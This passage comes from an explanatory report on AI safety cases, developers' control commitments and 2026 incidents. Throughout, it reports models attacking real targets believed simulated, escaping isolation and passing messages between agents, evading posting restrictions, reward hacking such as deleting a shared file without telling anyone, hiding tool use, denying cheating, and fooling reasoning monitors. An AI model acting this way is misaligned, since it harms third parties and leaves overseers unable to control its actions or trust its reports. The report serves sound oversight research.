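Of these, only the Hugging Face breach clearly involved models getting past a barrier meant to contain them. In Anthropic's four cases the barrier was missing, and the company believes that proper isolation would have prevented all of them. That supports Suleyman's order. But Anthropic also argues that secure infrastructure can only be one layer, and that Claude should "behave appropriately when other layers fail". The next time someone misconfigures a test environment, the model's alignment will be the main protection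 left.

Anthropic found that each case of bad behaviour involved only one copy of the model, which stuck to its assigned task and did not try to hide what it had done. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

### How a safety case works

A developer that says its system is under control needs to explain what it means by that and why anyone should believe it. It can do this with a safety case. For example, a company could write one if it wants its engineers to use a new model to write code for the next six months.

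The company should start with a claim that names the harm, the use, the period and the acceptable risk, because "the model is safe" is too vague to check. For example, it might claim that, in six months of use by a specified group of engineers with specified permissions, there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model commits serious sabotage without anybody noticing in time. Anthropic's standard covers sabotage that would permanently and considerably raise the risk of a later global catastrophe, but Anthropic gives no figure for the acceptable risk, so people can disagree about whether the case for a model's safety is strong enough.

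The argument then breaks the claim into smaller claims that together imply it. To sabotage the company's product, the model would have to write harmful code and the people reviewing it would have to miss it, so the claim holds if either step is unlikely enough. The company has to analyze every route to the harm this way, including data theft and tampering with the next model's training, because evidence about the other routes can't make up for one it overlooks.

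The company then gives evidence for each of the smaller claims, such as test results, records of earlier use, or measurements of how often reviewers catch bad code. The evidence will vary widely in quality, and the case can be no stronger than the weakest part it depends on.

Finally, a reviewer who did not write the case looks for routes it missed and for other explanations of the evidence. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and its policy calls for an expert and disinterested outside reviewer once models pass its threshold for automating research. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a voluntary accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 also calls for an external auditor to assess whether safety controls work. The reviewer needs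 to see the raw evidence, because a summary could leave out whatever the developer overlooked.

A finished case covers only the system and the use it describes. If the company gives the model new permissions or trains a new version, it has to check whether the argument still holds.

### The model cannot do the harm

The simplest argument that a model can be controlled is that it lacks the ability to cause the harm in question. If that is true, its aims don't matter and the safeguards can be poor. Anthropic expects early safety cases about sabotage to rely heavily on this argument.

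The argument that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability stops working when the developer can no longer show that the model fails, which may happen before anyone shows that it succeeds. Anthropic reached that point with its biology tests. The Zero Energy result goes further in cybersecurity, since OpenAI can hardly argue after it that its best models, without safeguards, are unable to break into a well-designed network.

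The argument that a model is not capable enough to be dangerous may hold a little longer for sabotage, because Anthropic notes that irreversible sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed. A developer could concede that its model can write harmful code but argue that the model cannot hide the code from reviewers. That depends on the reviewers' skill as well as the model's, so it is partly an argument about safeguards.

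### The safeguards would stop it

A developer can also argue that the model is able to cause harm but that access limits, monitoring and human review would prevent it. The great advantage of this argument is that it can hold even if the model is badly aligned. It fails when the model becomes better at evading the checks than they are at catching it.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic ran its monitoring systems on the records to see what they would have caught. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviours involved. Another set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation and the monitor accepted this. A monitor that relies on the model's own account of events can make the same mistake as the model.

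The length of agents' records is another problem, because a single agent can now work for hours and leave more than a person would want to read. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) describes results from HackBench, Meta's test of how well AI models can find cheating in such records. The benchmark contains 169 records, with an average of 264 commands each, and typically only one of the commands is a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms, and only one other model scored above 53. Researchers had inserted the cheating in 128 of the records, so real cases might be easier or harder to spot, but scores this low are a poor basis for a safety case.

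### The model is not inclined to do it

Once a system is very capable, a developer may have to argue that it could do the harm and get past the safeguards, but won't. Unlike the other two arguments, this one doesn't depend on the system staying weaker than something else, so it could in principle hold for a superintelligence. It is also the hardest to support, because the developer has to show how the system will behave in situations nobody has tested.

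Some of the best public evidence on inclination concerns cheating at ordinary work. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the checks on a task while violating its purpose. The test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

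Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. InternetUA reports 4.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers seem to have a good deal of influence over cheating, and it does not simply rise with ability.

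Safety researchers worry that minor misbehaviour, such as deleting a colleague's file, points to much more serious problems, such as escaping human control. Cawley (2026) makes this connection in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, and there is some evidence for it. InternetUA mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. The attack on Hugging Face was itself an attempt to cheat on a test.

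A low rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, though. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), an earlier Astra model made unauthorised attacks more often than two older OpenAI models. The institute simulated all the targets and turned off the filters that would normally block such attacks. In July it had tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. A developer therefore can't learn much by asking a model whether it behaved.

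It isn't always clear what counts as cheating. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told Astra that he was testing its ability to play chess and left a chess program within its reach. Astra used the program in all 20 games and never disclosed this. After he defined "your own ability" as its own reasoning, Astra did not use the program in any of five further attempts. The first result could be dishonesty or a reasonable reading of a vague instruction. People and AI models are also often unreliable judges of whether an agent cheated. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) addresses this by building known shortcuts into the tasks, so that a program can detect automatically when an agent takes one.

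An inclination might also change as a model becomes more capable. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, discussed this in a June 2026 podcast interview. In Reed's summary, he thinks the companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has compelling evidence that they will keep working as AI advances from human level to superintelligence.

### What a clean test record proves

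Even if a model never misbehaves in testing, the developer can only put an upper limit on how often it will misbehave later. Suppose a developer runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If the true chance of failure in each trial is p, the chance of getting such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. To find out how large p could plausibly be, set that chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the solution is

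p ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a failure, statisticians would say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. If the rate were any higher, a clean record would turn up less than one time in twenty.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1 percent. If people use the model a million times a day, that limit still allows 1,000 failures a day. The developer would need three million trials without a failure to lower it to one failure a day.

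Even one catastrophic failure is too many. Suppose a developer wants to be 95 percent confident that the chance of any catastrophe in a year is below 1 percent. At a million uses a day, that requires about 110 billion trials without a failure. Nobody will run that many realistic tests, so for the worst harms a safety case also needs a reason to think that the failure cannot happen, or that something else would stop it.

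The rule favors the developer because it assumes that the trials are independent and that the testers notice every failure. If a test runs 25 scenarios five times each with no failures, treating all 125 runs as independent gives a limit of 2.4 percent. But a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably do so again, and if the repeats add nothing, there are only 25 trials and the limit is about 12 percent. Missed failures also raise the limit. If the testers catch only six failures in ten, 3,000 apparently clean trials count as only 1,800, and the limit rises from 0.1 to about 0.17 percent.

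The formula is too rough for very few trials, but the exact calculation is easy. Hoang's five games without the chess program are consistent with a model that would still use it up to 45 percent of the time. Since the model had used the program in all 20 earlier trials, the five games are good evidence that the definition made a difference, but weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

### Models that can recognise a test

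The 3/n rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Anthropic searched about 481 million records from tests and training for further incidents and found only the four incidents, which took place over seven runs, or about one run in 70 million. Yet when Anthropic recreated the main features of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The 481 million records came from many models and mostly from tasks that gave them no opportunity to attack anyone, so they were very weak evidence of what Mythos 5 would do when it had the opportunity.

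Anthropic's testing before release had missed the problem for much the same reason. None of the cybersecurity exercises had both given mixed signals about whether the setting was real and set a task with no permitted solution. The company has since added such an exercise but expects other gaps remain.

In that case, the testers had not thought of the right situation. A model that can tell tests from real use creates a worse problem, because it could behave well in every test and differently afterwards. The clean record would then show only that failures are rare in tests, and the failure rate in real use could be anything.

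Partial recognition also weakens the evidence. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, but behaves in the rest as it would in real use. Only 300 of 3,000 clean trials are then informative, so the limit rises from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. If it recognises 99 percent, only 30 are informative and the limit is about 10 percent. The developer doesn't know how many tests the model recognised, so it can't work out which limit applies. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help if the model recognises them all.

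In its policy, Anthropic does not guarantee that it will meet its own standard on sabotage, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic adds that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, people should consider that the systems may have manipulated key evidence.

In the Mythos 5 incident, the model made the opposite mistake. It treated the real world as a test, or at least kept writing that it was one, and did things that would have been harmless in a simulation. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly when Anthropic recreated the incident. They took harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating that the setting was simulated. They were right about that, so Anthropic can't tell from this how often they would do the same on the real internet.

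### Reading the model's reasoning

If a model's behaviour in tests is ambiguous, the developer can look at how it reached its decisions. Current models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and this text is often the easiest evidence to get.

In 2026 Anthropic learned not to take a model's account of its own beliefs at face value. In July it reported that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed, as they had written, that the targets were part of a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic had re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, varying the evidence that the internet was real. Clearer evidence made the model more likely to mention possible harm but had little effect on what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence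 was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown individual pieces of the same evidence without the history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative, since reading it reveals less when a model does more of its thinking internally. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

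Interpretability research tries to get around this by examining the activity inside the model. Anthropic's team used to aim for a full account of how a neural network works. That would be excellent evidence for a safety case, because people who understood every mechanism in a model could check its aims without waiting to see what it did. But a full account has proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had already turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering, as it explained a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

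The more modest tools are useful. Some translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic now runs monitors based on them in its products. Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough yet to be a primary line of defence. The Mythos 5 investigation helps explain why. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity only "weakly" suggested that its statements differed from its internal state, even though the researchers knew which incident to examine and had weeks to do it. A monitor has to assess new behaviour quickly. And as long as people understand only part of what goes on inside a model, a monitor that finds nothing wrong may have checked the wrong part of the model's activity.

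## What have the developers promised, and which step do the promises cover?

Nobody can yet show convincingly that a very capable system is under control, so a lot depends on what developers have promised to do when they are unsure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that many developers' policies share, including a commitment to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. But METR notes that every policy is different. One company may promise to stop training in a situation where another promises only to publish a report.

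Anthropic and OpenAI are useful to compare because both have a threshold for AI that takes over AI research. Anthropic's is in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's is in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In November 2026 OpenAI also described the safeguards it uses at each stage from training to release. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, covers them in detail.

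| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds closest to loss of control | AI that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results; AI that replaces the research staff or doubles the rate of progress | AI that outdoes human research scientists, or makes a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Training | Will delay it in certain competitive situations | Will halt it until the company has specified adequate safeguards |
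| Internal use | Will publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model poses significantly greater risks | Requires a safety review before staff use a model outside sealed research systems |
| Public release | Will keep misuse safeguards at least as strong as now, and analyse any significantly more capable model | Will not release a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk |
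| Main evidence | A Risk Report every three to six months | Tests of abilities, alignment and safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group |
| Who checks | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust; outside reviewers in some cases | A board committee; outside assessors in a pilot scheme |

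OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company said in August that its framework, most of which dates from December 2023, no longer fits the systems it is building. OpenAI still used the framework to classify Astra in September.

### Anthropic's three columns

The core of Anthropic's policy is a table that lists abilities that call for more protection, Anthropic's own plans for each, and its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendations set the most demanding standards. Anthropic hopes to follow them but writes that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to doing so.

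The statements in the middle column vary a good deal in strength. For models that could help amateurs make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic says it "will maintain or improve on" its existing ASL-3 protections. That is a real promise because the protections already exist, and weakening them would break it.

The promise about loss of control is much weaker. The relevant row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that can act independently and deceptively enough to make catastrophic sabotage plausible. The right column gives the recommended standard, which is a strong argument that such sabotage will not happen. In the middle column, Anthropic promises only that its Risk Reports will describe its systems' abilities and inclinations, its monitoring and the overall risk. If Anthropic found that it could not make the recommended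 argument, under this row it would have to report the problem but would not have to stop using the model.

Anthropic has promised to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks, even if the model adds relatively little to the risks from rivals' models, and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify those risks. Employees, customers or governments might act on such an admission.

Anthropic also promises to delay development in some circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing. In other circumstances, it would "strongly consider" pausing. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, as any company is with or without a policy.

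Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of planned safety work, is even less binding. The company calls the items "public goals" rather than hard commitments, though it promises to report whether it meets them. By April it had met two, by launching ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

Precise promises are easier to check than vague ones. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and that in certain tests it had not used some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anyone with the records could confirm that the round finished late. Deciding whether a company has made a "strong argument" for safety takes judgment, and under the current policy the company is the first to judge.

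### When has AI automated research?

The last row of Anthropic's table concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams. For now, Anthropic applies this row only to AI research. It considers the threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, defined as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold crossed if AI progress has at least doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research, and looks likely to accelerate further.

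Doubling the speed is a bigger change than it sounds, because progress multiplies. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and methods that are three times as efficient, so effective compute grows by

3 × 3 = 9 times

Double the speed means fitting two such years into one, so effective compute would grow by

9 × 9 = 81 times

Anthropic compares the new speed with two baselines that exclude significant help from AI: the rate it would expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. This keeps a single unusually good year from triggering the threshold.

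In July 2026 Anthropic decided that its threshold would not be crossed if AI only made up for a slowdown in human researchers' progress. Suppose a chip shortage meant that people working without AI would achieve only threefold growth in a year, and AI researchers contributed another factor of three. AI would have doubled the speed of progress compared with what people would manage without it, but total growth would still be ninefold, no faster than before. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and it argues that in this case the trend would be likely to continue rather than accelerate.

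That makes sense for spotting runaway growth. But in this example AI produces half the progress, so it could greatly influence the next model. A company in that position would need protection against sabotage, even though the stricter recommendations for automated research would not yet apply.

It is also hard to tell whether a model has crossed the threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of it, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and involved more subjective judgment than it would like. The company sensibly published a report on the model's sabotage risk without waiting to resolve the doubt.

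Once a model crosses the current threshold, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" system that would keep records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The company would also systematically test its models' alignment. These measures are substantial, but they don't include a promise to stop training or using the model. Anthropic writes that it cannot alone "make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

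### OpenAI's promise to halt

OpenAI's framework tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI promises not to release a model at the "High" level until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of such harm. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

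A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in self-improvement if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks. If a model reached that level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

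OpenAI's halt would therefore come later than Anthropic's threshold. If AI research became three times as fast, only Anthropic would have crossed its threshold. If it became six times as fast, both companies would have crossed theirs, but only OpenAI has unconditionally promised to stop at that point. The comparison is rough because the companies use different measures and baselines.

The halt may also be short, because it lasts only until OpenAI specifies safeguards that meet a standard it sets itself. The same instruction to halt applies to Critical cybersecurity abilities. After placing Astra at that level in September 2026, OpenAI went ahead with stronger safeguards.

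Several of the abilities that matter most for loss of control do not trigger a halt. OpenAI puts them in a separate group called Research Categories. They include a model's ability to work towards a harmful goal for a long time without human direction, hide what it can do during tests, undermine safeguards, and copy itself while resisting shutdown. If a model can undermine its safeguards, OpenAI would require proof that the safeguards still hold, but only if the model is also at High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas. If a model can copy itself and survive on its own, OpenAI's listed response is to start tracking that ability.

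OpenAI makes this division because it formally tracks an ability only if, among other tests, it can measure the ability and identify a plausible route from it to severe harm. A threshold is hard to apply without a measurement. But the most direct forms of loss of control are the hardest to measure, so OpenAI's commitments on them are the weakest.

OpenAI partly fills this gap by requiring protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of any model at the High level for cybersecurity. It requires this because a model that is good at hacking might get past the monitoring and sealed environments that OpenAI uses against every other danger.

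OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's top leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which supports this process, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

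### The other developers

Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI signed the Seoul pledge in 2024, but the frameworks that developers published in 2025 set very different rules for carrying it out. Companies revise these frameworks often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so some details have probably changed.

Google DeepMind came close to requiring models to pass a safety review before internal use. It already reviewed a safety case before releasing a model that had reached one of its critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

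Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 set stricter consequences. Meta would stop development at its highest risk level and withhold release at the next one down. However, the levels covered fewer risks, only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, so Meta had no threshold specifically for loss of control.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, did set a condition for loss of control in its August 2025 framework. To be fit for release, a model had to lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. The number makes the promise easy to check, but it is extremely lenient. A model could also be perfectly honest on such a test and still take actions that nobody had authorised.

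In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 that covers loss of control among other risks. It has yellow lines, which serve as early warnings, and red lines, beyond which a developer should suspend deployment or development. The framework is mainly guidance for developers in general, so it is closer to Anthropic's right column than to its middle one.

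Microsoft's February 2025 framework included advanced autonomy among the abilities it tracked, and the company said it would pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not mitigate. In September 2026 Mustafa Suleyman added a code of conduct for developing Microsoft's own models. Herrera reported in Fortune that it centres on keeping models under control and putting people first, with a clear chain of command and a set of constraints. Rules like these describe how a model ought to behave, but a capability-gated commitment also needs a test of whether the model does so and a consequence if it does not. Suleyman wants companies to disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties", which would help outsiders run such tests.

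### Does a gate at release come too late?

A check before release works best against misuse by the public, but many of the ways developers could lose control of a system arise earlier. When Axios reported in November 2026 that AI company employees feared their strongest models were too unsafe to release, Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

日本時事新聞 reports that the model mainly responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. A release policy, however strict, would not have applied to it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they left each other messages through an internal service for managing software components and reached the internet through the same service.

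OpenAI was not monitoring that model when it escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, whom Constantin cites. Any rule that applies strict safeguards only to models already thought to be dangerous has this weakness. OpenAI has since made a new monitoring system mandatory for reinforcement learning on all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system examines the model's internal activity as it produces each token, or small piece of text, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. It adds about 20 percent to the computing required, which is a lot for models that may not bring in any revenue yet.

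A smaller incident shows why an internal mistake can be hard to undo. OpenAI had told its long-running model to share an experiment's results only on the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions, then posted the results on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was a harmless improvement in training a small language model, but OpenAI could not have taken it back if it had been dangerous.

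Models that help build their successors create a slower problem. Employees might use one model to write training code, produce training examples for the next model, and grade that model's answers. If the first model has a harmful tendency, it could pass it on through the examples or grades. It might also distort the tests people use to judge the new model, which could then look safe when the developer decides whether to release it.

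Fast research could also outpace Anthropic's reporting. Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. OpenAI's Critical threshold describes a pace of one generation every four weeks. At that pace, the next model could exist before the analysis came out, and six generations could pass between Anthropic's regular Risk Reports, which may be six months apart. Anthropic will review in each report whether its decisions to use such models internally still look reasonable, but by then the models may have done most of their work.

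A model can also be stolen before release, as soon as training produces its weights. In May 2025 Anthropic said that its ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders or insiders under pressure from a state. It argued that so few employees could steal a model that they made little difference to the risks it was then guarding against. For AI that automates research, it recommends security roughly at SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, to protect against very well-resourced attackers. That recommendation is in the right column, while in the middle column Anthropic promises to complete research projects on how to reach unprecedented levels of security.

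Conditions on release are still useful despite these dangers, because release gives a model millions of new users, some of whom will try to make it cause harm, and can give it access to many more systems. But a developer that wants to prevent loss of control also needs rules for its own staff, and possibly for training.

### Powerful models behind closed doors

Keeping a model in-house can also reduce scrutiny. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI publishes its test results in a system card when it releases a leading model, and that outside organisations test its most capable models before release. A model that is never released could miss both, even if it is the company's most powerful.

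OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European rules. It applies to released models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI adds that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires.

Anthropic addresses the problem more directly. Its Risk Reports must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. This includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. At least 200 employees receive the complete report. Anthropic may remove sensitive details from the public version but must disclose that it has done so. It has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop employees from raising safety concerns in public.

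Secrecy also makes a concentration of power harder to notice. A company whose AI could do the work of thousands of researchers might pull far ahead of its competitors before any of them knew. Anthropic lists "rapid disruptions to the global balance of power" among the dangers of automated research. It recommends that developers guard against malicious insiders with the highest levels of access, "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic's own chief executive helps decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate.

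Outside experts could provide some scrutiny without a public release. Anthropic requires a full outside review only when a report covers a model past its automated-research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The trust can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and will publish their findings. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30 days to respond, so their criticism would usually arrive after the executives had decided. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether the results were safe.

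### OpenAI's reviews between stages

According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's arrangements of November 2026 have three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, so the first review comes before internal deployment. Each review considers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release.

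OpenAI does not think it can rely on alignment alone during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. It trains frontier models without internet access and places three barriers around them: a sandbox that limits what a model can do, a virtual machine that separates the model's work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through these barriers.

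OpenAI gives several reasons for being strictest at this stage. The models have not finished their safety training, and researchers may run them on a much larger scale than customers do. In one case, 10,000 agents worked together on the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that no person checks individually.

The design includes a way to stop a model quickly. In September a research agent sent questions to an outside chatbot by exploiting a flaw in the system that translates internet names into addresses. Monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking at it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. A central system called Control Room can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It works even if a researcher's program has no stop function,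 and the models' output also stops if Control Room fails.

Most release commitments don't include a check before internal deployment. OpenAI calls this step a major change in risk, because the model may then have access to the internet and to the company's chat system, source code and infrastructure. Before deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction. Others replay records of employees' past programming work to see how the new model would have behaved. OpenAI also installs the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public, and monitors everything the model produces.

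Before a public release, OpenAI runs further tests and reviews the alerts from internal use for changes in behaviour, so internal use informs the release decision. But serious harm could already happen during internal use, so the review before it is arguably more important than the one before release.

These reviews are more binding than the safety cases OpenAI proposed in September. The company conceded that safety cases are harder to make for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power, because AI systems show new behaviour at each level of ability. It is working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

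OpenAI still runs the staged reviews itself. According to 日本時事新聞, the Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at each stage, and the board's safety committee supervises. Since November the company has also begun to bring in outsiders. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations that will examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They can look at models the public may never see, but OpenAI still decides whether a model moves to the next stage.

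## What have developers done when a model outran its safeguards?

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves whether a model moves to the next stage, so the best way to judge their promises is by what they have done when a model outran its safeguards. Several times, they have held a model back or stopped work on it. What they withheld and what they gave up by doing so varied considerably.

### GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4

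In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only the smallest version, with 124 million. The company feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a larger version in May, another in August and the full model on 5 November, almost nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI explained why it released the full model in a post called *GPT-2: 1.5B release*. It had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and the full model seemed little more dangerous than the version already public. In a survey by Cornell researchers, readers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the smaller version. Two other researchers had published their own replication of the full model in August, so withholding the original protected hardly anyone by November. OpenAI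 had no product to sell at the time, so GPT-2 is poor evidence of how a company behaves when customers are waiting.

Anthropic had customers waiting when it finished Claude Opus 4, but it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons. In one trial, people using Opus 4 wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored these about two and a half times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model on 22 May 2025 with its ASL-3 protections in place as a precaution, as *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* explains.

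Anthropic withheld nothing, because its safeguards were ready in time. The designers of these commitments hoped for this outcome, in which the rule leads a company to do the safety work early without delaying its release. But Anthropic had also made its condition easier to meet by deciding that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders, a change that took effect only eight days before the release. It may have been right that insiders added little risk, but when a company relaxes a condition just before it applies, outsiders can't tell whether it could have met the original one.

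### Two months of restricted access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was extremely good at breaking into software. According to *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*, the model found thousands of serious flaws, 99 percent of which were still unrepaired. It also produced a working attack on the Firefox browser in 72 percent of attempts, compared with less than 1 percent for the previous model.

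Anthropic gave only about 50 organisations access to the model. Eleven of them, including Google, Microsoft and Apple, worked together in a scheme called Project Glasswing, and Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted to let companies that maintain important software repair it before attackers had a similar tool.

About two months later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in Fortune. It came with new classifiers, which Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* describes as covering cybersecurity, research biology and distillation (using one model's answers to train another). At least one of these areas is as much about protecting Anthropic's business as about safety.

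The new safeguards had problems from the start. Anthropic was also quietly downgrading certain requests, but changed course within days when users objected. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reported that others had apparently found ways around the guardrails soon after the release, but still judged the cautious rollout justified. A dispute with the US government followed. Later that June, the blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #173* that it was the seventh day of a "pause in the deployment of frontier AI capabilities". He argued that no filter could separate attack from defence as finely as this one was trying to, and that to stop people getting around it, Anthropic would have to remove much of Fable's ability to write code.

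The restricted period gave some defenders a head start, but it did not produce reliable safeguards. Anthropic ended the restrictions when it had new filters, before anyone knew how well those filters would work once the public had access.

By August Anthropic had an even stronger model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that staff used it "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent to Mythos 5's 50.3 percent, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. Mowshowitz could think of several good reasons to keep it internal: it might be too dangerous to release, it might help competitors move faster, or Anthropic might have specialised it for internal work.

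Anthropic's decision to withhold the model counts as a safety measure only if danger was the reason for it, and even then the company gave up less than it seems. A company that keeps its best research model to itself loses some sales but gains a research assistant that its rivals don't have. An analyst quoted by Axios thought Anthropic would probably reach AGI first if other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not commit to pausing internally.

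### OpenAI's pauses of August and September

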